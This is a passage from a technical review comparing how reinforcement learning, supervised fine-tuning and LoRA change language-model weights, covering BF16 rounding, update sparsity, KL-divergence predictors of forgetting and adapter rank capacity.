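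They also checked which individual weights changed. RL changed fewer of the principal weights, the entries that matter most to the strongest patterns, than chance would predict, and more of the small weights. Rounding could also explain this, because BF16 rounds away more updates to large weights, and principal weights tend to be larger. Judging by the set sizes in one of their experiments, about 48% of principal weights were in the low-magnitude group, compared with 69% of other weights. Even if RL applied equal updates to every weight, a smaller share of principal weights would therefore show a change.

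Their most inventive test rearranged a model's weights without changing what it does. In an attention layer, one matrix produces a list of numbers and a later matrix reads it. If R is a rotation, one can apply R to the first matrix and to the second so that the two cancel:

output = C R Rᵀ Wᵀ = C Wᵀ

where C stands for the signals between the two matrices and W for the second matrix. The model gives exactly the same answers, but its individual weights are different. Zhu and colleagues did this in two layers of a four-billion-weight model, and in one of them they also shuffled the attention heads. They then ran RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. In the altered layers, the overlap fell to the level of chance. In all the others it stayed high.

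This is good evidence that the starting weights determine where changes appear, since the model behaved the same at the start of both runs. It doesn't show why, because a rotation changes both the geometry that is supposed to steer the changes and which weights can change in BF16. For example, rotating a pair of weights (0.02, 0.0001) by 45 degrees turns them into roughly (0.014, 0.014). Before the rotation, a step of 0.000003 changes the second weight immediately. Afterwards, it takes about ten such steps to change either weight.

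The third experiment restricted training to chosen weights. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics and averaged its scores on four tests:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
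| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The results rank as the theory predicts, but the differences are modest. Training the weights chosen by the theory scored only 0.9 points higher than training a random set of the same size after 320 steps, and 1.5 points higher after 500. Training the non-principal half of the weights scored 1.6 points higher than training the principal half after 320 steps, and 1.5 points higher after 500. Rounding could again contribute to these differences, since changes to large weights take longer to reach the BF16 copy that the model runs on. Adewuyi and colleagues successfully trained a random 1% of the weights after raising the learning rate, so RL doesn't depend on the particular weights it normally changes.

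A final experiment compared two forms of LoRA. Ordinary LoRA adds a matrix that initially has no effect. A variant called PiSSA starts from the strongest patterns of the original matrix and trains those, so the model learns in its principal directions. If RL works best away from these directions, PiSSA should have no advantage.

Zhu and colleagues tried three ranks and three learning rates on the 1.5-billion-weight model, then repeated the comparison at one rank on a three-billion-weight Llama model. PiSSA showed no clear gain over LoRA, and at the higher learning rates its training often collapsed early while LoRA's stayed more stable. This result doesn't depend on counting changed BF16 weights, so it is useful support for the theory. However, PiSSA's two trainable matrices both start with sizeable values, while one of LoRA's starts at zero, so the same learning rate can change the model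 more under PiSSA. The collapses may therefore reflect step size as well as direction.

### Shared positions, unrelated directions

If the starting weights guide RL, separate runs from the same model should change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five such runs, which used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one (the Jaccard overlap). In one typical matrix, the average overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance.

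If every run changes 60% of the weights, the overlap expected by chance is 0.43, which means that 60% of the weights changed in one run also change in the other. An overlap of 0.58 raises that share to about 73%. This is more than chance would produce, but over a quarter of the weights changed in one run still don't change in the other.

Some of this agreement must come from rounding, because all five runs started with the same small weights, and updates to small weights are the least likely to be rounded away. Rounding less readily explains why the changes formed stripes along whole rows in some matrices and whole columns in others. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place. Small weights scattered through a matrix would not produce stripes, though rows or columns with generally smaller weights might.

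Updates that change the same weights need not point in the same direction. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) change the same four weights but are orthogonal. In *Sparsity Curse*, the updates of separate RL models were very nearly orthogonal.

This causes a problem for model merging, which combines separately trained models by averaging or adding their updates. Averaging preserves two updates if they are identical but halves the strength of each if they are orthogonal. When *Sparsity Curse* merged two seven-billion-weight RL models, every standard method produced a model that did worse on mathematics word problems than the average of the two originals. Merging two SFT models improved performance. The two RL models came from separate projects, so differences in their training may explain part of the mismatch.

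The evidence favours a position between the two sides of the dispute. RL updates are dense in 32-bit numbers, so RL changes most of the network. Where the changes become visible depends on the pretrained model, as Zhu and colleagues say. But most of their tests can't distinguish between RL changing certain weights less than the rest and RL changing them just as much while BF16 hides the result. Repeating the comparisons of positions with 32-bit weights, and ranking the weights by how far they moved, would largely settle this.

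### Comparing SFT and RL at equal learning rates

Developers usually use a lower learning rate for RL than for SFT. The learning rate largely determines which updates are big enough to change a weight after rounding, so this difference alone could produce much of the contrast in sparsity.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". The training text can come from the teacher, as in SFT, or from the student, as in RL. Everything else can stay the same, which is hard to do when comparing SFT with RL.

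They trained a Llama model with one billion weights for 150 steps and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.000001. Between 85% and 90% of the weights were unchanged at a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 52% to 60% at 0.00005. The source of the training text mattered much less than the learning rate, and training on the teacher's text gave updates at least as sparse as training on the student's text in every matched comparison.

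This contradicts the idea that on-policy data is what makes RL updates sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues found a large difference in sparsity between SFT on a model's own answers and ordinary SFT, but they compared different models, using public checkpoints whose developers had chosen their own learning rates. SFT updates can also be sparse without on-policy data. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports sparse updates in robot-control models when SFT weights its examples to limit each change.

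Distillation still differs from RL, because the student gets a detailed target for every token, whichever model wrote the text, while RL often gives a single reward for a whole answer. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compared SFT and RL directly, with the same learning rate and amount of data, and found that SFT moved the weights much further. The SFT updates were also more redundant, since removing part of them hardly affected performance, while removing part of an RL update clearly hurt it. The experiment did not count how many weights changed in BF16, but weights that move further will cross more rounding boundaries.

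The learning rate therefore explains much of the contrast, but probably not all of it. The rest may come from the direction of the steps, which is far more consistent in SFT than in RL. For the weight of 0.02, about 20 steps of 0.000003 in one direction are enough to change the BF16 value, but it typically takes about 400 if each step goes up or down at random.

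## What predicts forgetting, output change or weight change

RL usually damages a model's older skills less than SFT does. The number of changed weights is a doubtful explanation, since much of the sparsity of RL updates comes from rounding. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended most closely on how far training had moved the model's outputs on the new task, as measured by KL divergence.

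### Forgetting at equal new-task scores

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool-use requests. RL used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, stronger models supplied the example answers. They measured forgetting by the drop in scores on six unrelated tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

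A training method can appear to cause little forgetting just because the model learned little from it. To allow for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, then compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. At the same score on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all their old skills, while the SFT models had lost a substantial part of theirs. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses on other tasks. SFT showed the same trade-off on chemistry in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

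### A digit task with many correct answers

Finding the cause required hundreds of runs, and RL on language models is too expensive to repeat that often or to continue until learning stops. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a toy version with a small network and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network names a digit but only has to get its parity right, so any even digit counts as correct for a picture of a 4. As in language tasks, many different ways of answering earn a perfect score, and some are much closer than others to what the model did before.

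They pretrained the network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. In one SFT version, every even digit was labelled 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, even digits were labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. Each method produced about 500 models, counting checkpoints saved during training.

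For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measure of change | R² in the digit task |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, old model first (forward KL) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, new model first (reverse KL) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between old and new outputs | 0.80 |
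| Weight change, with more weight on changes that affect the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal signals | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL, the RL models and both kinds of SFT model fell on the same curve, so knowing the training method did not help predict forgetting once the KL divergence was known. In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. They give figures for the weight measures only in the digit task, so the numerical evidence that output change predicts forgetting better than weight change comes from a very small network.

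They could not score sparsity or rank as predictors, because no update was sparse in 32-bit numbers and all of them were full-rank.

The failure of the first weight measure is surprising because it uses the Fisher information for the old task and, for small updates, should approximate the KL divergence on that task. The updates may have been too large for the approximation to hold.

To test whether output change causes forgetting or is only closely correlated with it, Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the outputs deliberately. For each image, they calculated the perfectly accurate label probabilities closest to the pretrained network's own and drew SFT labels from them. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than RL. They also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and it matched RL on both tasks. SFT can therefore preserve old skills at least as well as RL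 if its example answers are close enough to what the model already does.

### Why training on its own answers keeps a model close

Suppose a model gives three possible answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are correct. RL with a right-or-wrong reward samples from these answers and reinforces the correct ones. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling the rest gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The KL divergence of this distribution from the old one is

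0.625 log(0.625/0.5) + 0.375 log(0.375/0.3) = 0.22

An SFT dataset might contain only the second answer. A model that always gives it is just as accurate, but its divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.20.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no distribution with perfect accuracy is closer to the old one than the rescaled distribution. For any such distribution q, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(q ‖ old) = KL(q ‖ rescaled) + log(1/0.8)

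The last term is 0.22 for every q, and the first term is zero only when q is the rescaled distribution. For the model that always gives the second answer, the first term is 0.98.

They also prove that repeated policy-gradient steps lead to the closest policy with perfect accuracy, but only for families of distributions with a regular shape that neural networks do not generally have. The theorem therefore explains a tendency of RL but does not guarantee it for a real model.

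The lemma uses KL divergence with the new distribution first, but the best predictor of forgetting is forward KL, which puts the old distribution first. Forward KL is infinite if an answer's probability falls from 0.2 to zero, but the comparison still works if the model keeps a 1% error rate. Splitting the other 99% between the correct answers in their old proportions gives a forward KL of 0.43, while giving 98.5% to the second answer and 0.5% to the first gives 2.55. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calculates KL in both directions for models with the same success rate.

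Either on-policy data or negative examples might be what keeps an RL model close to its starting point. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Model's own answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce forgot about as little as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which both used the model's own answers, also reached a given chemistry score with a smaller KL divergence than the other two methods. The benefit therefore came from on-policy data and did not need negative examples.

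### Old and new peaks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, SFT raised its score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

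Their explanation also uses KL divergence, but they measure the model's distance from the distribution it is learning, not from the original model. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), which is large when the model gives little probability to outputs that are likely under the target, so the model has to spread out to cover the target. RL minimises KL(model ‖ target), which lets the model settle on one part of the target. On the usual view, this should make RL forget more, because nothing forces the model to keep covering its old answers.

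Chen and colleagues simulated old knowledge and a new task as two bell-shaped peaks on a line. A model with a single peak had to leave the old position to reach the new one. By the time it had learned the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under the SFT-like method and 0.70 under the RL-like method. When the model had two peaks, the RL-like method could move one and leave the other in place. The SFT-like method also drew probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues consider the two-peak case more realistic because a language model already has many kinds of behaviour. Even in that case, the RL-like method began to forget when they placed the new task further away.

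The two-peak result depends partly on the learning rate. The SFT run that forgot used a learning rate 15 times that of the RL run. At the RL run's rate, SFT did not learn the new task within 1,000 steps.

The choice of training target also affects forgetting. In the theory of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour, while the SFT target includes only as much of it as the training data contain. If 10% of the examples show the old behaviour, the ideal SFT model gives it 10% of its probability. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such comparisons of RL and SFT therefore reflect the targets as well as the direction of KL.

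Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers sampled from the initial model. After training on general-knowledge questions this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when a larger model had written the answers. It should have forgotten little, because by the lemma above the sampled answers follow the closest distribution with perfect accuracy. But its KL divergence from the initial model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Training had evidently moved it far from the distribution that its data came from, perhaps because it overfitted the few sampled answers to each question. Forgetting mostly disappeared in the Qwen models when Chen and colleagues sampled new answers at the start of every pass through the data, so it seems to matter that the answers come from a recent version of the model.

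### Reward variance as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a seven-billion-weight model on seven image-question tasks in a row. At the end, its scores were on average 10.4 points below their earlier peaks with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. They attribute the difference to the variance of the reward. Their theorem concerns the interference that a single training step causes, which they define by how strongly the step affects outputs on earlier tasks:

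expected interference from RL ≈ variance of the reward × interference from SFT

The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is s(1 − s), where s is the model's success rate. It has a maximum of 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and is 0.09 when the model succeeds 90% of the time, so an RL step should interfere at most a quarter as much as an SFT step.

This does not fit GRPO well, because the theorem uses an advantage equal to the reward minus a baseline, whereas GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the variance. Chen and colleagues also tested REINFORCE, an older RL method without GRPO's advantage calculation. It learned less than GRPO but generally forgot about as little, which suggests that the form of the advantage is not what protects old skills.

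Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL, so some of the forgetting they attribute to SFT may come from larger steps.

### SFT with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared two SFT runs that trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on older skills. Developers who chose settings only by the tool-use score would have picked the model that forgot far more.

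They then retested the case where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT do the most damage, Llama-3.1-8B trained on general-knowledge questions. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and the model kept almost all of its older skills, so on-policy data is not necessary for low forgetting. It isn't sufficient either, because an on-policy form of distillation also caused heavy forgetting at some settings, although it was less sensitive to them than SFT.

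Shenfeld and colleagues compared many settings for each method, so this objection applies less to their result. But the lowest SFT learning rate they tried was 0.00001, and an even lower rate might have narrowed the gap. Joshi and colleagues' findings are also compatible with the idea that output change drives forgetting, since a lower learning rate may preserve old skills by keeping the model's outputs closer to the original ones.

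Other results also suggest that the effect of the training method depends on the model and the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares SFT in two larger models, both trained on answers from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Forgetting was much broader in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the teacher. After SFT, Qwen3-14B even did better than the RL models on a difficult science test outside its training data. In the robot-control experiments of *Simple Recipe Works*, RL avoided forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA.

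### Where KL divergence predicts poorly

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. RL had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but KL did not reliably rank the two kinds of SFT. For example, Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own answers, with a divergence of 3.0. It lost less after SFT on a larger model's answers, 11.9 points, with a divergence of 9.2.

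In another test, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on documents containing new facts. They compared several fine-tuning methods and correlated each model's KL divergence on the new documents with its loss of older skills:

| Model | Documents | Correlation with lost instruction following | Correlation with lost mathematics |
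|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each figure is based on only six data points, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The results give the relationship little support outside the tasks where Shenfeld and colleagues found it, but they do not refute it.

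Padmanabhan and colleagues also had each model rephrase the documents before training on them. This did not reliably reduce forgetting. On the news articles, the Qwen model's instruction-following score fell from 80.7 to 65.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 63.9 with training on the rephrased articles. The rephrased wording was closer to the model's own, but the facts were still unfamiliar, and the text stayed fixed during training.

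Forgetting mainly affected instruction following, mathematics and programming, the skills that post-training had improved most. Across the seven tests of older skills, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 to 0.98 in three of the models and at 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. On one reasoning test, post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 56.5 to 47.4, and training on the news articles raised it to 53.9. This pattern is consistent with post-training changing behaviour only shallowly, so that new training easily disturbs it. Because the KL for the new task is a single figure, it cannot show which skills are at risk.

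Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a more direct counterexample. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training it with RL. The RL model's outputs differed more from the original model's than the SFT model's did, yet it kept more of its older skills. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on for the science task, compared with 52% after SFT. But they measured KL on the old tasks rather than the new one, and studied only one model, so this is not an exact test of Shenfeld and colleagues' claim.

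*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a different measure of distance between outputs. In a small experiment, two models with almost the same drift by this measure (0.01093 and 0.01092) forgot very different amounts, with one keeping 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

There is a mathematical reason to expect exceptions. A model cannot forget an old task without changing its outputs on that task, and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit of this kind. For a right-or-wrong reward, the standard inequality behind the proof gives

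change in success rate on the old task ≤ √(KL on the old task / 2)

If the KL divergence over whole answers on an old task is 0.02, the success rate on that task can change by at most 10 percentage points. There is no such limit when KL is measured on the new task. In principle, a model could completely change its answers to chemistry questions without changing its answers to programming questions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why change on the new task should disturb old skills.

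Measuring KL on old tasks is harder in practice because a language model has too many skills to test, but developers can use a sample of pretraining text instead. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on such text prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same text, which is further evidence that keeping outputs stable protects old skills. It also finds that some forgetting is unavoidable when a model has too little capacity for both old and new material.

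### Sparse updates and learning ability

RL tends to cause less forgetting, and the evidence favours small changes in outputs over sparse changes in weights as the explanation. KL divergence is an imperfect predictor of forgetting, but experiments that deliberately kept outputs close to the original ones did reduce it. Nobody has shown that deliberately making updates sparse does so.

These results are about forgetting and don't test the model's ability to learn. Comparing methods at equal new-task scores deliberately leaves out how easily each model learned.

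The seven-task experiment of Lai and colleagues gives a hint that a model can forget heavily without losing its ability to learn. The SFT model forgot the most, but it still reached 62.2% and 58.2% on the last two tasks, compared with 61.6% and 57.5% for a model trained on all seven tasks together and 41.3% and 54.2% for GRPO. However, without a copy of the original model trained on those two tasks alone, we cannot tell whether the earlier tasks had slowed the SFT model's learning.

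## LoRA, which learns less and forgets less

LoRA lets researchers limit the rank of an update, one measure of how shallow it is, before training. With most methods, they find out how shallow the update was only afterwards. Researchers can therefore train the same starting weights with a tight limit, a loose limit or no limit. If the model learns poorly only under the tight limit, the limit is the cause, because the starting weights were the same in every run.

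### A low-rank addition to frozen weights

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only A and B, together called the "adapter". Every column of BA is a weighted sum of the r columns of B, so the rank of the update can't exceed r. The constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so adding the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior until training begins.

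At rank 16, A and B have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together. The full matrix has 16,777,216 weights, so LoRA trains about 0.8% as many. This share grows in proportion to the rank and reaches 12.5% at rank 256.

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer who removes the adapter gets back the original network, including its ability to learn. The developer can no longer do this after merging the adapter into W and discarding the original weights.

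### Programming and mathematics in Llama-2-7B

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. They trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and tried a range of learning rates for each method. They continued pretraining some models on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They instruction-tuned others with up to 16 passes over 73 million tokens of programming exercises or 103 million tokens of mathematics exercises.

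*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* measures the new skill with either HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It measures older skills by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

| Training | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full | Older skills, LoRA | Older skills, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
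| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.203 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.509 | 0.414 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the older-skill score after code instruction tuning, which is for rank 64. The new-skill scores are the best that each method reached, so a row's older-skill and new-skill scores don't always come from the same checkpoint.

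LoRA fell furthest behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. After 20 billion tokens of code, the best LoRA model was only about as good as full fine-tuning had been after 4 billion. In code instruction tuning, only a high rank closed the gap. After four passes through the data, the scores were 0.358 at rank 16, 0.417 at rank 64 and 0.498 at rank 256. In mathematics, rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is.

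*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* also compares forgetting at similar new-task scores. LoRA had the better trade-off for code but not for mathematics. In mathematics, full fine-tuning reached much higher scores without extra forgetting after continued pretraining, and had a slightly better trade-off than LoRA after instruction tuning. *Take Only What You Need* (2024) reports a similar effect of rank in models that handle both images and text, where higher ranks improved learning but increased forgetting.

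Biderman and colleagues also tried two older ways of restraining training, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. In code instruction tuning, models trained with either method learned and forgot about as much as models trained with ordinary full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less.

The rank limit might explain why LoRA learned less in continued pretraining. Biderman and colleagues counted how many directions it took to reproduce 90% of the variance in each full fine-tuning update. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the update needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and the required rank rose with more training.

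This doesn't prove that the new skill needed so many directions, because adding small random numbers to a weight matrix produces a similar spread. Full fine-tuning updates may use many directions only because nothing limits their rank. RL updates are nearly full-rank too, yet Cai and colleagues kept most of the trained models' accuracy with one direction per matrix. LoRA's scores rose with rank, which is better evidence that rank mattered.

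### The directions that cause forgetting

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two methods still differ when they learn the new task equally well. They trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy, but full fine-tuning damaged the model's predictions on pretraining text more. Learning less therefore can't be the only reason LoRA forgets less.

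They then compared the singular directions of the weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which they call "intruder dimensions". A direction y in the trained matrix counts as an intruder if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the original directions and ε is a chosen threshold. A direction can differ from every original one even when the originals span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction that leans equally towards all 4,096 originals has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

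Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B after LoRA training at ranks up to 256. They found almost none after full fine-tuning, and none after LoRA training on mathematics at rank 2,048.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W_new = W_trained + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its strength. The intruder is unchanged at λ = 1 and removed at λ = 0. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

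Much of the forgetting therefore came from a part of the update that contributed little to the new skill. The intruder dimension in each matrix has rank 1, so even an update of very low rank can cause considerable forgetting.

Shuttleworth and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 to train RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, with no matching gain in accuracy. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 in these runs and 0.59 in the Llama-2-7B models.

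LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but it doesn't steer the update away from the directions that older skills depend on. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to steer it away from them. Before training, they estimated how sharply changing each LoRA weight would raise the loss on older tasks. During training, they penalised changes to the sensitive weights most.

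They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16:

| Method | Older skills | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LoRA with a penalty on sensitive weights | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LoRA with a mild, equal penalty on all weights | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| LoRA with a strong, equal penalty on all weights | 65.7% | 18.4% |

The first penalty preserved 4 points on older skills, and the 0.8-point drop on GSM8K is within the variation between runs. Some of the forgetting under ordinary LoRA was therefore unnecessary for learning the new task. Sliwa and colleagues estimated sensitivity with examples from the same three datasets they used to measure forgetting, which could make the penalty look more effective than it is. But using examples from either of two of these datasets alone also reduced forgetting on all three.

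### When a low rank is enough

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab studied when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through instruction-following or reasoning data, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and chose the best learning rate for each condition.

At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Low-rank runs kept pace at first but fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for customers, saw a similar pattern with its own medical note-taking data. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning.

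The learning curve of a low-rank run can look just like plasticity loss, because the model learns well early in training and poorly later. But the original weights are frozen, so they haven't lost plasticity, and a higher-rank adapter on the same weights keeps learning from the same data.

LoRA can also fall behind full fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to rank. Its best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate is unfair to one of them. It also does worse with very large batches, and a higher rank doesn't fix this. Adapter placement matters too, since LoRA on the attention matrices alone, with 0.25 billion trainable weights, did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices, with 0.24 billion.

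Thinking Machines Lab attributes the effect of rank to capacity, the amount of information the adapter can store. Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. These figures allow a rough check of Biderman and colleagues' results. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is slightly larger than their model, a rank-256 adapter has about 0.7 billion weights and could store about 1.4 billion bits. Memorising their 20 billion tokens of code could take up to 20 billion bits, so it makes sense that LoRA fell behind.

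The same calculation does not explain the results for code instruction tuning. The 73 million tokens contain at most about 73 million bits, and a rank-64 adapter could store roughly 350 million, yet rank 64 scored 0.417 while rank 256 scored 0.498. A higher rank must therefore help in some way besides storage, perhaps by making a good solution easier to find.

### One bit per answer in reinforcement learning

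RL needs much less capacity than SFT. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

The explanation starts from the RL loss, which multiplies each answer's log-probability by its advantage. The gradient of the log-probability doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Everything the model learns about correctness therefore comes through the advantage, a single number per answer. If the advantage can take N values, it provides at most log₂ N bits.

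A right-or-wrong reward provides at most 1 bit of information per answer, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it provides 0.47 bits, and if the model always fails it provides none, however long its answers are.

In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, nearly ten times the number of bits the rewards provided. At 2 bits per weight, it could store almost 19 times that number. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers, so at one bit per answer, its rewards provided at most about 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result.

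Later work trained far fewer weights. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after RL on only 13 parameters (26 bytes). SFT on the same model worked best with at least a million trainable parameters. A 26-byte change can hardly contain new mathematics, so RL must mostly have brought out what the model could already do.

The bit count shows that a small adapter can hold what a model learns from the rewards, but training may still fail to find a good solution. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 12 parameter-efficient methods in RL experiments and found that those with too little capacity, including rank-1 adapters, did badly.

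Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained small models with RL for less than 24 hours on one GPU. The models consistently improved little at rank 8, while some improved clearly at rank 256. The best model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. The runs were often shorter than 300 steps, so the low-rank models may have needed more training rather than more capacity. Two models already specialised in mathematics or reasoning got worse at rank 256.

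Khan and colleagues describe the models that improved as plastic and the others as rigid. But they didn't compare either kind with an earlier checkpoint, so their results don't show that the "rigid" models had lost any ability to learn.

### When a higher rank makes RL fail

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found a much sharper failure at high ranks. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 difficult mathematics problems. With a batch size of 64, accuracy was between 76% and 79% at every rank they tried from 1 to 32, but fell to 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128.

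Larger batches give less noisy gradients, so they might have been expected to help. The failure instead spread to lower ranks:

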